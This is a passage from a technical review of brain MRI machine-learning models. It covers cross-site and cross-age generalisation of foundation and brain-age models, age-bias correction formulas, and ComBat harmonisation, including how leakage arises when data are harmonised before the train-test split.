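| Mager and Hansen | OpenBHB training sites | Six other sites |
| Luu and Tuchinov | 16 datasets | The 17th dataset |
| Munk and colleagues | Indian or Boston scans | Danish hospitals |

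In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues always trained the final predictor on scans from the same cohorts as the test scans. Their results show that one encoder can serve many tasks, and the ADNI result shows that it can be useful for a dataset it has never seen, if labels from that dataset are available. These experiments do not test whether a classifier trained at one hospital works at another.

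Both groups predicted scan type. BrainDINO reached an AUC of about 1.00, but its training and test sets drew on the same three collections, and 87% of the volumes came from a single meningioma dataset. Luu and Tuchinov also found high accuracy within datasets for every encoder, including an untrained one, but accuracy collapsed on new datasets. They did not test BrainDINO, so their experiments don't show how it would have done on new datasets.

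The brain-age result is also hard to interpret because the pooled datasets cover different ages. Wu and colleagues combined IXI, whose participants are adults, with LONG579, a study of children aged about 5, 7 and 9, and Pixar, a study of young children and adults. A model that can identify LONG579 scans by their scanner can predict age to within a few years from that alone. This shortcut still works on the test set when scans are split at random, so removing it would require testing on a held-out dataset.

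Wu and colleagues' simulated artifacts come somewhat closer to testing new scanners. When they strongly altered the contrast of the test images, BrainDINO's AUC for three-way classification in ADNI fell from 0.69 to 0.63, while the AUC of another encoder, BrainMVP, fell from 0.62 to 0.42. BrainDINO's age error rose from 5.5 to 7.6 years. Strong ringing and uneven brightness harmed its age predictions more than the contrast change did.

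### Tests on African scans

Foundation models learn mostly from North American and European scans, so scans from African hospitals are an important test of whether they work elsewhere. In *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026) compared African datasets with Western ones on two tasks. For the dementia task, they used data from 50 people in a Nigerian dataset and 97 in OASIS-4, an American clinical cohort. They trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, five times.

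| Model | Nigerian dataset (AUC) | OASIS-4 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, trained from scratch | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BrainIAC, frozen | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3DINO, frozen | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MedSAM2, frozen | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Medical-SAM2, frozen | 0.59 | 0.68 |

MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2 are segmentation models, which may explain their weak results at classification. Mouheb and colleagues compared tumour outlining on BraTS-Africa and a Dutch collection. MedSAM2 had a Dice score of 0.86 on the African scans and 0.82 on the Dutch ones, but the researchers gave it a box around each tumour, drawn using the correct outline. Without a box, a frozen 3DINO with a trained decoder scored 0.73 on the African scans and 0.78 on an equally large Dutch set. Adding 625 Dutch training cases raised 3DINO's Dutch score to 0.82. A network trained from scratch improved from 0.62 to 0.82 with the same addition.

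Mouheb and colleagues conclude that the foundation models have no inherent bias against African cohorts and that a dataset's size matters more than its origin. The tumour results support the claim about size. The evidence on bias is weaker because the classifiers and decoders were trained on scans from the same dataset as the test scans, so a model trained on Dutch patients could still fail when used in Nigeria.

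Mouheb and colleagues acknowledge that the age difference between patients and controls weakens the dementia result. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues, 2026) gives the average ages in the full Nigerian dataset as 65 for people with dementia and 34 for controls. A classifier could therefore reach a high AUC by estimating age alone.

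Akinmuleya and colleagues nevertheless found that frozen encoders failed on this dataset. They added people with Parkinson's disease, whose average age was 61, and trained linear classifiers to separate the three groups. On T1-weighted scans from 79 people, BrainIAC's balanced accuracy was 0.33, the same as guessing, while a transformer trained from scratch reached 0.47. With T1- and T2-weighted scans together, three of the four frozen encoders labelled almost everyone as having dementia.

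The third group makes the task harder, but it cannot explain why BrainIAC's features failed to separate controls from patients 30 years older, when the same encoder had an AUC of 0.85 in the other study. The features probably contained the information, but the way Akinmuleya and colleagues prepared the scans or trained the classifier failed to extract it. The transformer's better result is doubtful too. For nearly every scan type, maps of the regions that influenced its answers had a strong spot at one edge of the image, outside the areas where signs of dementia would be expected. The transformer may have learned a shortcut, which would have raised its score because its test scans came from the same three Nigerian centres as its training scans.

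## Testing a model across age groups

A new hospital usually has a different scanner and patients of different ages, and either difference can lower a model's accuracy. The effect of age is easiest to examine in brain-age models, because their errors are measured in years and each person's actual age is on record.

### Errors depend on the age range

A model that ignores the scan and predicts the middle age of the group for everyone can still have a low mean absolute error (MAE) if the age range is narrow. If ages are spread evenly over R years, people are between 0 and R/2 years from the middle, so this guess gives an MAE of R/4, which is 5 years for a 20-year range and 17.5 years for a 70-year range. With evenly spread ages, an MAE of 4.5 years is therefore only slightly better than guessing if the test covered people aged 60 to 80, but much better if it covered people aged 18 to 88. If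 ages follow a bell curve, guessing the mean gives an MAE of about 0.8 standard deviations.

de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, measured this effect in UK Biobank and Cam-CAN. They predicted age from regional brain volumes, cortical thickness and surface area with gradient tree boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Within each dataset they trained on nine tenths of the people, predicted the ages of the rest, and repeated this until everybody had a prediction.

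| | UK Biobank | Cam-CAN |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37,156 | 622 |
| Age range | 45–82 | 18–87 |
| Standard deviation of age | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| MAE, years | 4.14 | 7.40 |
| Root mean square error (RMSE), years | 5.17 | 9.13 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual age | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| R² | 0.53 | 0.75 |

By MAE, the UK Biobank model looks much better. By correlation and R², the Cam-CAN model does, although it learned from a sixtieth as many people. RMSE resembles MAE but gives large errors more weight, and its relation to the spread of ages explains the reversal:

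R² = 1 − (RMSE / standard deviation of age)².

Guessing the mean gives an RMSE equal to the standard deviation and an R² of 0. The UK Biobank model's RMSE is 69% of what guessing would give, and the Cam-CAN model's is 50%.

Correlation depends on the age range too. Suppose a model's predictions scatter around the true age with a standard deviation of 5 years, whatever the person's age. The correlation is 0.96 in a group whose ages vary as much as Cam-CAN's, but only 0.59 among UK Biobank participants over 65, whose ages have a standard deviation of 3.7 years, even though the model is equally precise in both groups. Readers need the spread of ages, or the error from guessing, to interpret any of these scores.

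Da Costa, Dafflon and Pinaya (2020), in *Brain-Age Prediction Using Shallow Machine Learning*, trained a separate model for each of the 17 sites in a brain-age competition, with MAEs from 1.16 to 9.78 years. A site's MAE correlated more strongly with its age range (0.71) than with its number of participants (0.12). Ballester, da Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Brain Age at Slice Level*, list the ages at the same 17 sites. If both papers number the sites alike, the site with the lowest MAE had 19 participants, whose ages had a standard deviation of 1.27 years. Guessing the mean age for all of them would give an MAE of about 1.0 years, so the model for that site did no better than this guess.

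A small error can also mean that a model predicts age well. Franke and Gaser (2019), in *Ten Years of BrainAGE as a Neuroimaging Biomarker of Brain Aging*, describe a model with an MAE of 1.1 years for 394 people aged 5 to 18. The participants' ages had a standard deviation of 3.9 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of about 3 years.

### Why young people look older and old people look younger

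Age bias follows from the way regression works. A scan is compatible with several ages, so a model that minimises squared error predicts the average age of the training participants with similar scans. The less information a scan contains about age, the closer that average is to the mean age of the whole training group. If scans contained no information about age, the best prediction for everybody would be the group mean, or the median for a model that minimises absolute error.

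Let the scan give a noisy reading of age, x = a + e, where a is the person's age and e is noise with variance τ². If the training ages have mean m and variance σ², the best linear prediction is

m + b(x − m), with b = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

The average prediction for people of age a is m + b(a − m), where m is the mean age in the training data and b is the slope of predicted age against true age. Their average brain-age gap is −(1 − b)(a − m). If m is 40 and b is 0.8, the model predicts an average age of 64 for 70-year-olds and 24 for 20-year-olds, even if all of them are healthy.

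The slope depends on the training group as well as on the scans. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8 years, the slope is 0.8 when the training ages have a standard deviation of 16 years, and 0.2 when they have a standard deviation of 4 years. Training on only a narrow age range therefore shifts a model's predictions more strongly towards the middle of that range.

Age bias can make two sites differ in average brain-age gap even when their subjects are equally healthy. With the same model, healthy people have an average gap of +2 years at a site where the mean age is 30, and −5 years at a site where it is 65. A researcher could mistake this 7-year difference for an effect of the scanner or of local health. The bias can also hide the effect of disease. If dementia patients average 75 years old and healthy volunteers 60, their average gaps would be −7 and −4 years without any illness,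 so the patients' brains would have to look 3 years older than normal for the two groups to have the same average gap.

de Lange and colleagues show what happens when a test group is older than the training group. They trained one model on UK Biobank participants with a mean age of 64.2 and applied it to groups of the same size with a rising minimum age. In the table, the mean predicted age and the RMSE follow from the ages and gaps that they report.

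| Ages tested | Mean age | Mean gap | Mean predicted age | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–82 | 64.2 | −0.1 | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| 55–82 | 66.2 | −2.0 | 64.2 | 5.1 |
| 60–82 | 68.2 | −4.0 | 64.2 | 6.0 |
| 65–82 | 70.6 | −6.4 | 64.2 | 7.7 |

The error first falls slightly, because ages in a narrower group are easier to guess, and then rises as the group's ages get further from the training mean. In the oldest group, R² is below 0, so predicting the group's own mean age for everyone in it would have worked better than the model.

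The bias in this table is larger than the shrinkage of predictions toward the mean can explain. The spread of the gaps before and after correction implies a slope of about 0.5, which would give the oldest group a mean gap near −3.3 years. But the mean prediction was 64.2 years for every group. The likely cause is the scaling of the brain measurements, from which the researchers subtracted the median in each run. If they used each test group's own median, they removed the brain shrinkage that distinguishes people over 65 from the rest.

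Age bias can also look like a site effect. Ballester and colleagues compared predicted with actual age at each of their 17 sites and found significant differences at six. Four of these fit age bias, since the model overestimated ages at two sites with mean ages of 21 and 26 and underestimated them at two with mean ages of 44 and 63, against an overall mean of 36. The other two sites had mean ages of 34 and 36, too close to the overall mean for age bias to explain much. One of them showed the error in all three versions of the model, which makes it the best candidate for a real site effect. The researchers credit their split, which kept each site's proportion the same in the training and test data, with removing site effects, but this split also means that the model was tested only on sites it had seen in training.

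### Correcting age bias

The usual correction fits a line to the predictions for healthy people,

predicted age = α × age + β,

and then moves each new prediction by the distance between that line and the true age:

corrected age = predicted age + age − (α × age + β).

In the example above, α is 0.8 and β is 8. A 70-year-old with a predicted age of 64 gets a corrected age of 70 and a gap of 0. A 70-year-old with a predicted age of 69 gets a corrected age of 75 and a gap of +5. Fitting a line to the gap against age and subtracting it from the gap gives the same result, and including age as a covariate in later analyses has nearly the same effect.

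The formula contains the person's true age, which makes corrected accuracy misleading. For a model that predicts 40 for everyone, the fitted line has α = 0 and β = 40, so the corrected age is 40 + age − 40, which is every person's true age. de Lange and colleagues showed the problem in real data by shuffling the ages of up to 75% of the UK Biobank participants before training. The worst models improved most after correction. For the unshuffled model, correction lowered the MAE from 4.14 to 2.97 years and raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.90. Fitting the line on separate people gave almost the same improvement, so it does not solve the problem.

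Studies should therefore measure accuracy on uncorrected predictions and use the correction only to compare gaps. *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* follows this rule. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* instead compared three corrections and adopted the one with the lowest MAE. That criterion favours a formula that adds the true age, whether or not it produces more meaningful gaps.

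Another version of the correction does not need the true age of the new person:

corrected age = (predicted age − β) / α.

A prediction of 64 again becomes 70, but a prediction of 69 becomes 76.25. Dividing by the slope α multiplies all differences between people, including errors, by 1/α. These differences become 1.25 times as large with a slope of 0.8 and five times as large with a slope of 0.2. The functional MRI study *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) reports a correction that removed the bias but raised the variance of the gap from 80.75 to 123.34 and the MAE from 7.30 to 8.79 years.

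Both versions depend on whose scans are used to fit the line. The training scans are a poor choice because a network fits them more closely than new scans, which makes its bias look smaller. In *ERMoE* (2025), dividing by a slope learned on the training data raised the slope on 797 ADNI test scans from 0.887 to only 0.949, which implies a training slope of about 0.935. The correlation between gap and age weakened from −0.287 to −0.125 but did not reach 0. Scans held back from training give a better estimate of the line if they cover the ages of the people it will be applied to.

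Colman, Pontillo and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis*, fitted the line on such a validation set. They trained convolutional networks on scans of healthy people aged 18 to 95 from 14 sites and averaged the predictions of the best five. For FLAIR images, the correction weakened the correlation between gap and age from −0.241 to −0.033 and raised the MAE from 2.81 to 2.89 years. For T1-weighted images, the correlation weakened from −0.340 to −0.081 and the MAE rose from 2.84 to 2.91 years. The MAE rose only slightly because these models had little bias to start with.

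Adjusting for age and sex could not correct for a new scanner, though. The researchers also applied the models to people from Prague, a site absent from training. After the adjustment, healthy people there had an average gap of −0.50 years with the FLAIR model but +3.79 years with the T1-weighted model. Patients with multiple sclerosis had average gaps of 7.07 years with the FLAIR model and 7.66 with the T1-weighted model. Without healthy people from the same scanner for comparison, a reader of the T1-weighted results would attribute all 7.66 years to the disease, about twice the 3.87-year difference between patients and controls.

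A straight-line correction can also leave bias at particular ages if the true pattern is curved. *A multimodal ensemble stacking model improves brain age prediction* describes a method that takes a person's brain-age gap, subtracts the average gap of healthy people of the same age, and divides by the standard deviation of those healthy people's gaps. This requires good estimates of the average and standard deviation at every age, and the result is no longer in years.

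Developers can also rebalance the ages in the training set. Korbmacher, Lie and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal predictors of disability progression and processing speed decline*, used SMOGN, which creates artificial examples of underrepresented ages, to expand their training set from 58,317 to 150,517 examples. They still applied a linear correction afterwards. The formula for b shows why rebalancing is not enough on its own. Rebalancing can move the training mean and widen the spread of ages, but noise in the scans still pulls predictions towards the middle. If most of the 80-year-olds come from one hospital, rebalancing also adds more examples that carry traces of that hospital's scanner.

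### Lifespan models tested on young people

In *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models*, Jirsaraie, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022) tested whether two models trained on people of all ages work for people between 8 and 22, and whether training on people more similar to that group helps. One model was DeepBrainNet, the slice-based network whose age estimates were inconsistent between GE and Siemens scanners in the travelling study by Bos and colleagues. The other used gradient tree boosting on 1,118 measurements of cortical thickness, surface area and volume, with separate models for males and females. Their original training sets had 11,729 and 35,474 people respectively, aged from 3 to about 95.

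The researchers made two more versions of each model. For the age-restricted version, they kept only training participants aged 8 to 21, which left 1,794 for DeepBrainNet and 3,382 for the tree-boosting model. Most of the remaining scans came from Siemens Trio scanners. For the retrained version, they added scans from HCP-D, a study of development that used a newer Siemens scanner, the Prisma. They updated DeepBrainNet's existing weights with these scans and retrained the tree-boosting model from scratch.

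They tested all six versions on three samples. Two came from the Preschool Depression Study (PDS), which followed 167 young people and changed from a Trio to a Prisma scanner after its third round of scans. The third was the half of HCP-D that they had kept out of training. Each cell in the table gives the slope of predicted age on actual age, the MAE in years and the correlation. The last row is calculated from the spread of ages in each sample.

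| Model | PDS, Trio (mean age 11.6) | PDS, Prisma (17.4) | HCP-D, Prisma (13.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBrainNet, original | 1.43 / 4.0 / 0.58 | 1.55 / 22.9 / 0.40 | 1.95 / 21.7 / 0.78 |
| DeepBrainNet, age-restricted | 1.05 / 1.7 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 4.4 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 4.7 / 0.79 |
| DeepBrainNet, retrained | 0.80 / 1.4 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 1.2 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 1.8 / 0.84 |
| Tree boosting, original | 0.95 / 3.4 / 0.33 | 1.07 / 8.8 / 0.29 | 0.80 / 2.8 / 0.70 |
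| Tree boosting, age-restricted | 0.74 / 2.1 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 1.6 / 0.39 | 0.31 / 3.4 / 0.73 |
| Tree boosting, retrained | 0.73 / 2.3 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 1.4 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 1.9 / 0.83 |
| Guessing the sample's mean age | 0 / about 1.4 / – | 0 / about 1.2 / – | 0 / about 3.3 / – |

The original DeepBrainNet predicted an age of about 40 for the average 17-year-old scanned on the Prisma. The PDS participants were older by the time they were scanned on the Prisma, so age and scanner changed together. But the HCP-D participants were close in age to the younger PDS group and had errors almost as large as those of the older PDS group, which suggests that the scanner or its protocol was the main cause. Within PDS, the settings stayed the same except for a shorter echo time, and the newer scanner had a 32-channel coil instead of a 12-channel one. Tree boosting was less sensitive to the change, but its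 error still rose from 3.4 to 8.8 years in PDS.

Restricting the training ages reduced most errors and flattened the slopes, as the formula for b predicts. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the purpose. Jirsaraie and colleagues call the original tree model the most accurate overall because its slopes were closest to 1 and its intercepts were relatively small, but the retrained DeepBrainNet had the smallest errors. In both PDS samples, however, no version clearly beat guessing the sample's mean age for everyone, so the small errors there are little evidence of how well the models estimate age from a brain scan.

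The correlations are more informative here, because a constant offset or a flat slope does not change them. They rose in all three samples for both models when the researchers restricted the training ages, even though the tree model lost nine tenths of its training data. Training on people of similar ages therefore helped more than including a large number of older people. However, both restricted sets were still fairly large. *Brain-age prediction* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy levelled off above about 1,600 participants, so a much smaller restricted set might not have done as well.

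Jirsaraie and colleagues also measured how closely the results from the three versions of each model matched for the same person. Neither type of model was consistently better. The results from DeepBrainNet's versions differed most for the youngest and oldest people in each sample, and differed more when image quality was poor. The results from the tree model's versions differed most for the youngest people, and image quality made no difference, perhaps because the model's software first reduces each scan to anatomical measurements.

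The least accurate model had the strongest associations with cognition. The researchers compared brain age with scores in five areas, including working memory and vocabulary, in the two Prisma samples. The original DeepBrainNet showed significant associations in seven of ten tests and the age-restricted version in five, while no other version had more than one. In every case, a lower predicted age was associated with a better score. A network that predicts an age of 40 for teenagers is not measuring maturity in years, so its output may reflect some other property of the images that correlates with test scores. That property could be head motion, although the researchers adjusted for image quality, age and sex.

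When the researchers removed the age bias afterwards, the models' median MAE fell to 0.88 years. They think this improvement may be artificial and point out that a correction fitted to a group may be impractical in a clinic that assesses one patient at a time.

### Newborns and fetuses

The brain changes so fast before and just after birth that researchers measure age-prediction errors in weeks. In *SurfAge-Net*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predicted age from the thickness, folding depth and curvature of the cortex. Their network estimates one age for the whole brain and one for each of 160 regions. They selected 976 scans of fetuses and healthy term newborns from the Developing Human Connectome Project (dHCP), used 80% for training, and tested the network on scans from the same project and from two Chinese hospitals. The table gives the error in whole-brain age in weeks and, for the hospitals,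 the correlation in brackets.

| Model | dHCP | 16 term newborns, Gansu | 49 fetuses, Lanzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurfAge-Net | 0.45 | 0.63 (0.83) | 1.02 (0.96) |
| MS-SiT | 0.51 | 1.82 (0.74) | 1.26 (0.90) |
| PVTv2-B1 | 0.57 | 1.59 (0.73) | 1.10 (0.88) |
| PVTv1-Tiny | 0.60 | 1.18 (0.67) | 1.28 (0.89) |
| PoolFormer-S12 | 0.68 | 1.26 (0.43) | 1.77 (0.96) |

All five models did worse at the hospitals, and their accuracy on dHCP poorly predicted the size of the drop. MS-SiT's error was only 0.06 weeks higher than SurfAge-Net's on dHCP but nearly three times as high on the newborns. SurfAge-Net's error more than doubled on the fetuses, whose images came from a different sequence and needed additional reconstruction. Gansu had only 16 newborns, so the exact ranking of the models there is uncertain.

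SurfAge-Net had a lower correlation on the newborns than on the fetuses, despite a smaller error. He and colleagues attribute this to the small number of newborns. A narrower age range would also lower the correlation, as in the UK Biobank tests. On the fetuses, PoolFormer had the same correlation as SurfAge-Net but a much larger error, which suggests that it ranked them well by age but that its predicted ages were shifted or stretched.

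Errors of this size matter because the clinical effects are small. In dHCP, the cortex of extremely preterm babies looked about 0.4 weeks younger than expected. In Gansu, even moderately preterm babies showed an average delay of about 0.7 weeks. The Gansu babies may have been less mature, or the scanner may have shifted the model's predictions, and 16 healthy newborns are too few to tell which. Models for infants may also need their own training methods, but testing any such method would require healthy infants from the new hospital.

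### When the scanner gives away a person's age

A network can use the scanning site as a cue to age when sites recruit different age groups. In the 14 sites that Colman and colleagues combined, mean ages ranged from 30 in Graz to 76 in ADNI. The number of people and the spread of ages at each site imply that site alone explains about 63% of the variance in age. In the 17-site competition data, site explains about 33%. The FLAIR model must have learned much more than site to reach an R² of 0.955, but its test scans came from the same sites as its training scans, so recognising the sites may have helped.

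The formula for shrinkage shows how this cue affects the predictions. In an example with two equally large sites, the mean ages are 30 and 70, the standard deviation within each site is 4 years, and a scan gives age with a noise of 8 years. A network that can recognise the site minimises its error by pulling each prediction towards that site's mean, so the slope of predicted age against true age within each site is 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2. Its MAE is about 2.9 years, compared with about 6 for a linear model that cannot recognise the site. The slope over both sites together is 0.97, so the model appears to have almost no age bias, yet it would predict an age of about 37 for a 65-year-old at the younger site. The usual age-bias correction, fitted to both sites together, would barely change the predictions.

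Comparing a model's errors by age band within each site reveals the problem. Earlier papers have used both parts of this method. *Brain aging in major depressive disorder* plotted prediction errors by site and age group, and *A three-dimensional deep learning model for inter-site harmonization of structural MR images* compared sites separately at ages 20–30, 50–60 and 60–70, using only sites with more than 20 people in a band.

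1. Take uncorrected predictions for healthy people whom the model has not seen in training, including people from held-out sites.
2. Divide them into age bands, such as ten years for adults, one or two years for children and a few weeks for newborns.
3. For each combination of site and band, report the number of people, the mean gap, the MAE and the error from guessing the mean age of that group.
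4. Compare the mean gaps of different sites within the same band, and of different bands within the same site.
5. Fit the slope of predicted on actual age separately for each site and compare it with the slope for all sites together.

The pattern of the mean gaps helps identify the cause. In this table of invented examples, the model's training data from site A came mostly from young people, and the data from site B mostly from old people. The last row uses the two sites from the calculation above.

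| Cause | Site A, age 35 | Site A, age 65 | Site B, age 35 | Site B, age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bias (mean 50, slope 0.8) | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Constant scanner shift at B | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Site used as a cue to age | −4 | −28 | +28 | +4 |

Real results will mix these patterns, and differences in health or recruitment between the sites can resemble a scanner shift. Small groups also limit what the test can detect. If gaps have a standard deviation of 5 years, the difference between two groups of 20 people has a 95% margin of error of about 3 years. That is precise enough to detect a failure as large as DeepBrainNet's on the Prisma, but not a shift of one year.

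The most useful subjects for this test are people whose age is unusual for their site, such as the few 65-year-olds scanned at site A. Many collections have no such people, so some combinations of site and age are empty. These gaps also undermine statistical correction for site. Collections such as NKI and OASIS can fill some of the missing age bands.

The test also works for disease classifiers if you compare rates of false alarms and missed cases instead of the gap. A dementia classifier that relies on age will raise more false alarms among healthy 80-year-olds than among healthy 60-year-olds, and it will miss more of the younger patients. Its overall balanced accuracy can still be high if most of the healthy people in the test are young. In the Nigerian dementia dataset, where patients were about 30 years older than controls, few age bands are likely to contain enough of both groups for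 a fair comparison.

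## Statistical removal of site effects from measurements and features

If tests show that site affects a model, the developer can try to correct the numbers the model receives without changing the scans or the network. These may be anatomical measurements, such as cortical thickness in each region, or features from a frozen encoder. The standard correction for measurements is ComBat. Geneticists first used it to combine gene-expression data from different laboratory batches, and brain-imaging researchers later applied it to data from different scanners.

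### How ComBat works

ComBat describes one person's measurement y as

y = α + Xβ + γ(site) + δ(site) × ε.

Here α is the overall average. X lists the covariates, which are characteristics such as age and sex whose effects should stay in the data, and β gives the size of those effects. The site adds γ to the measurement and multiplies the spread between people by δ. ε contains everything else, including the person's individual anatomy. Each measurement has its own α, β, γ and δ. The calculation has five steps.

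1. For each measurement, fit a regression on the covariates and the site. This gives α and β.
2. Subtract α + Xβ from each person's value and divide by the standard deviation of the residuals, which puts all measurements on one scale.
3. Calculate the mean and spread of these remainders at each site, as first estimates of γ and δ.
4. Pull each estimate towards the average of that site's estimates for all measurements.
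5. Convert back to the original units and calculate

corrected y = (y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ.

Suppose the regression predicts a thickness of 2.50 mm for a woman of 60, and measurements from her site average 0.08 mm too high, with a spread 1.2 times too wide. If her scan gives 2.70 mm, the corrected value is (2.70 − 2.50 − 0.08) / 1.2 + 2.50 = 2.60 mm. ComBat treats the remaining 0.10 mm difference from the prediction as her own anatomy.

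Step 4 protects small sites, where a few unusual people could pass for a scanner effect. The pooled shift is

γ(pooled) = w × γ(this measurement) + (1 − w) × γ(site average), with w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²),

where n is the number of people at the site, τ² the variance of the shifts between measurements, and σ² the variance between people. Take a site where the hippocampus measures 0.8 standard deviations too large and the average shift is 0.3, with τ² = 0.1 and σ² = 1. With 10 people, w is 0.5 and the pooled shift is 0.55. With 100 people, w is 0.91 and the pooled shift is 0.75, close to the site's own estimate.

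Pooling assumes that a scanner affects the measurements in related ways. Yang and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold for distortions that vary across the head, such as those from an uneven magnetic field. Pooling only measurements of the same kind is also safer.

ComBat can also correct a network's output. Millar, Gordon and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced structural brain aging in preclinical autosomal dominant Alzheimer disease*, ran DeepBrainNet on scans of 436 people from families with inherited Alzheimer's disease. The 179 who did not carry a mutation should have had an average brain-age gap near zero at every site, but their gaps differed significantly between sites (p = 0.015). After the researchers applied ComBat to the predicted ages, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.63). This confirms that the correction worked in this sample, but it is little evidence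 that it would work for new people, because ComBat had estimated the site effects from these same people. ComBat also had only one number per person, so it could not pool information across measurements.

### Extensions of ComBat

The basic model assumes that each measurement changes linearly with age, which is wrong over a lifespan. Yang and colleagues describe several versions of the model that relax this or another assumption.

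| Version | What it changes |
|---|---|
| ComBat-GAM | Replaces the straight line for age with a smooth curve |
| ComBatLS | Also lets the spread between people change with age |
| CovBat | Also corrects how measurements vary together |
| Longitudinal ComBat | Gives each person their own baseline, for repeat scans |
| TS-ComBat | Replaces the covariates with each travelling subject's own average |

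Tao and colleagues found that a nonlinear classifier could still identify many sites from functional MRI features after ComBat. CovBat addresses this weakness. It first runs ComBat, then applies principal component analysis to the residuals and gives the components the same mean and spread at every site. Because each component is a weighted combination of measurements, this also makes the correlations between measurements more similar across sites. CovBat then converts the components back into measurements.

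Neural networks can model more complicated site effects. A conditional variational autoencoder compresses a person's measurements into a short code and reconstructs them from the code and a site label. Training penalises site information in the code, so changing the label gives an estimate of what another scanner would have measured. But if the sites differ in age, the network can misattribute age effects to site. DeepResBat, another method in Yang and colleagues' survey, therefore estimates and subtracts the covariate effects first, harmonises the remainder, and adds the covariate effects back. ComBat follows the same order. Both methods need data in which the effects of age and site can be separated.

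### When sites share no ages

Suppose one scanner has scanned only 13-year-olds, whose cortex averages 3.0 mm thick, and another only 70-year-olds, whose cortex averages 2.4 mm. The 0.6 mm difference combines the effect of 57 years of ageing with any difference between the scanners, and how much is attributed to each depends on the assumed rate of thinning.

| Assumed thinning per year | Due to age | Left for the scanner |
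|---|---|---|
| 0.005 mm | 0.285 mm | 0.315 mm |
| 0.010 mm | 0.570 mm | 0.030 mm |

Both rows fit the data equally well. If the developer assumes the slower rate, harmonisation removes more than half of the difference between the two age groups. If the faster rate is actually correct, most of the removed difference is due to ageing. A site probe cannot detect this mistake, because harmonisation makes the measurements less predictive of the scanner whichever rate is correct.

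In practice, ages vary a little within each site, so ComBat's regression will always return a rate. Suppose each site scans 100 people, with a standard deviation of one year in age and 0.1 mm in thickness among people of the same age. The standard error of the rate is then 0.1 / √200 = 0.007 mm per year. Over 57 years, this becomes an error of 0.40 mm, which is larger than either estimate of the scanner effect. If the standard deviation of age at each site were 10 years, the error would fall to 0.04 mm, but only if the cortex thins at a constant rate between the two groups. ComBat-GAM does not solve this problem, because its curve could take many shapes across the ages at which nobody was scanned.

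Leaving age out of the covariates is worse. ComBat then attributes the whole 0.6 mm to the scanners, and after correction the average 13-year-old and the average 70-year-old have the same cortical thickness. ComBat also removes the effects of any other characteristic that differs between sites and is missing from X, such as education or severity of illness. Wachinger and colleagues used an idea from genetics to extend ComBat to adjust for variation that affects many measurements at once. They found that harmonisation reduced the information about the source dataset, but warn that it can easily remove relevant information about individuals too.

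Before running ComBat, a developer should plot the ages at each site. If two age groups have no site in common, it is safer to harmonise each group separately and make no claims about the difference between them.

### Harmonising before the split

Many studies harmonise the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, which leaks information because the test data help determine γ and δ. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, measured the effect of this leak in simulations and in scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. They used ComBat with age and sex as covariates and modelled the effect of age as a curve.

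In one simulation, 10 sites had 25 people each. When the researchers harmonised only the training data, a classifier identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.100, which is chance. When they harmonised all the data before splitting it, the score fell to 0.054. This is probably because ComBat matches each site's average, taken over all its people, to the other sites. If a site's training people are slightly above that average, its test people must be slightly below it, so the classifier learns a difference that is reversed in the test data. The effect is smaller with larger sites, and with 250 people per site the second score was 0.085.

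The leak also made age predictions look better. With 10 sites of 25 people each, the error was 5.10 years with the leak and 5.47 years for people not used in harmonisation or training. With 250 people per site, the difference disappeared. Every simulated site had the same age range, so confounding between site and age did not affect these results.

The table shows the results for cortical thickness in the real scans. Site scores are balanced accuracies and age errors are in years.

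| Ages | Sites | Site, uncorrected | Site, harmonised before split | Site, harmonised after split | Age error, before split | Age error, after split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–13 | 11 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| 11–20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.69 | 1.76 |
| 18–87 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 10.85 | 10.88 |
| 5–87 | 36 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 7.35 | 7.55 |

ComBat removed most of the site signal in either order. The leak lowered the age error by at most 0.2 years, which is small compared with the errors that new scanners cause. It did not lower the error in the youngest group, but there the model did no better than guessing the average age.

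Leakage more clearly affected whether harmonisation appeared to remove the site effect entirely. Marzi and colleagues ran eight analyses, four with cortical thickness and four with fractal dimension, a measure of how intricately the cortex folds. They estimated the chance score for predicting site by shuffling site labels only among people of similar age, because age alone helps predict the site. When they harmonised the data before splitting it, the site effect appeared to be gone in at least four of the eight analyses. When they correctly split the data first, this happened in only one.

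The correct order of steps is:

1. Divide the people into training and test sets.
2. Fit ComBat on the training people only, and save α, β, γ and δ.
3. Correct the training people's measurements and train the model on them.
4. Correct the test people's measurements with the saved values, without fitting anything again.
5. Apply the trained model to the test people.

Cross-validation requires repeating all five steps for every split. Marzi and colleagues published a software component that does this automatically inside scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library.

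### New sites and unknown covariates

The steps above work for new people from sites already used to fit ComBat. ComBat has no saved γ and δ for a held-out site, and it needs a reasonable number of scans from that site to estimate them. Millar and colleagues, for example, excluded sites with fewer than five eligible people.

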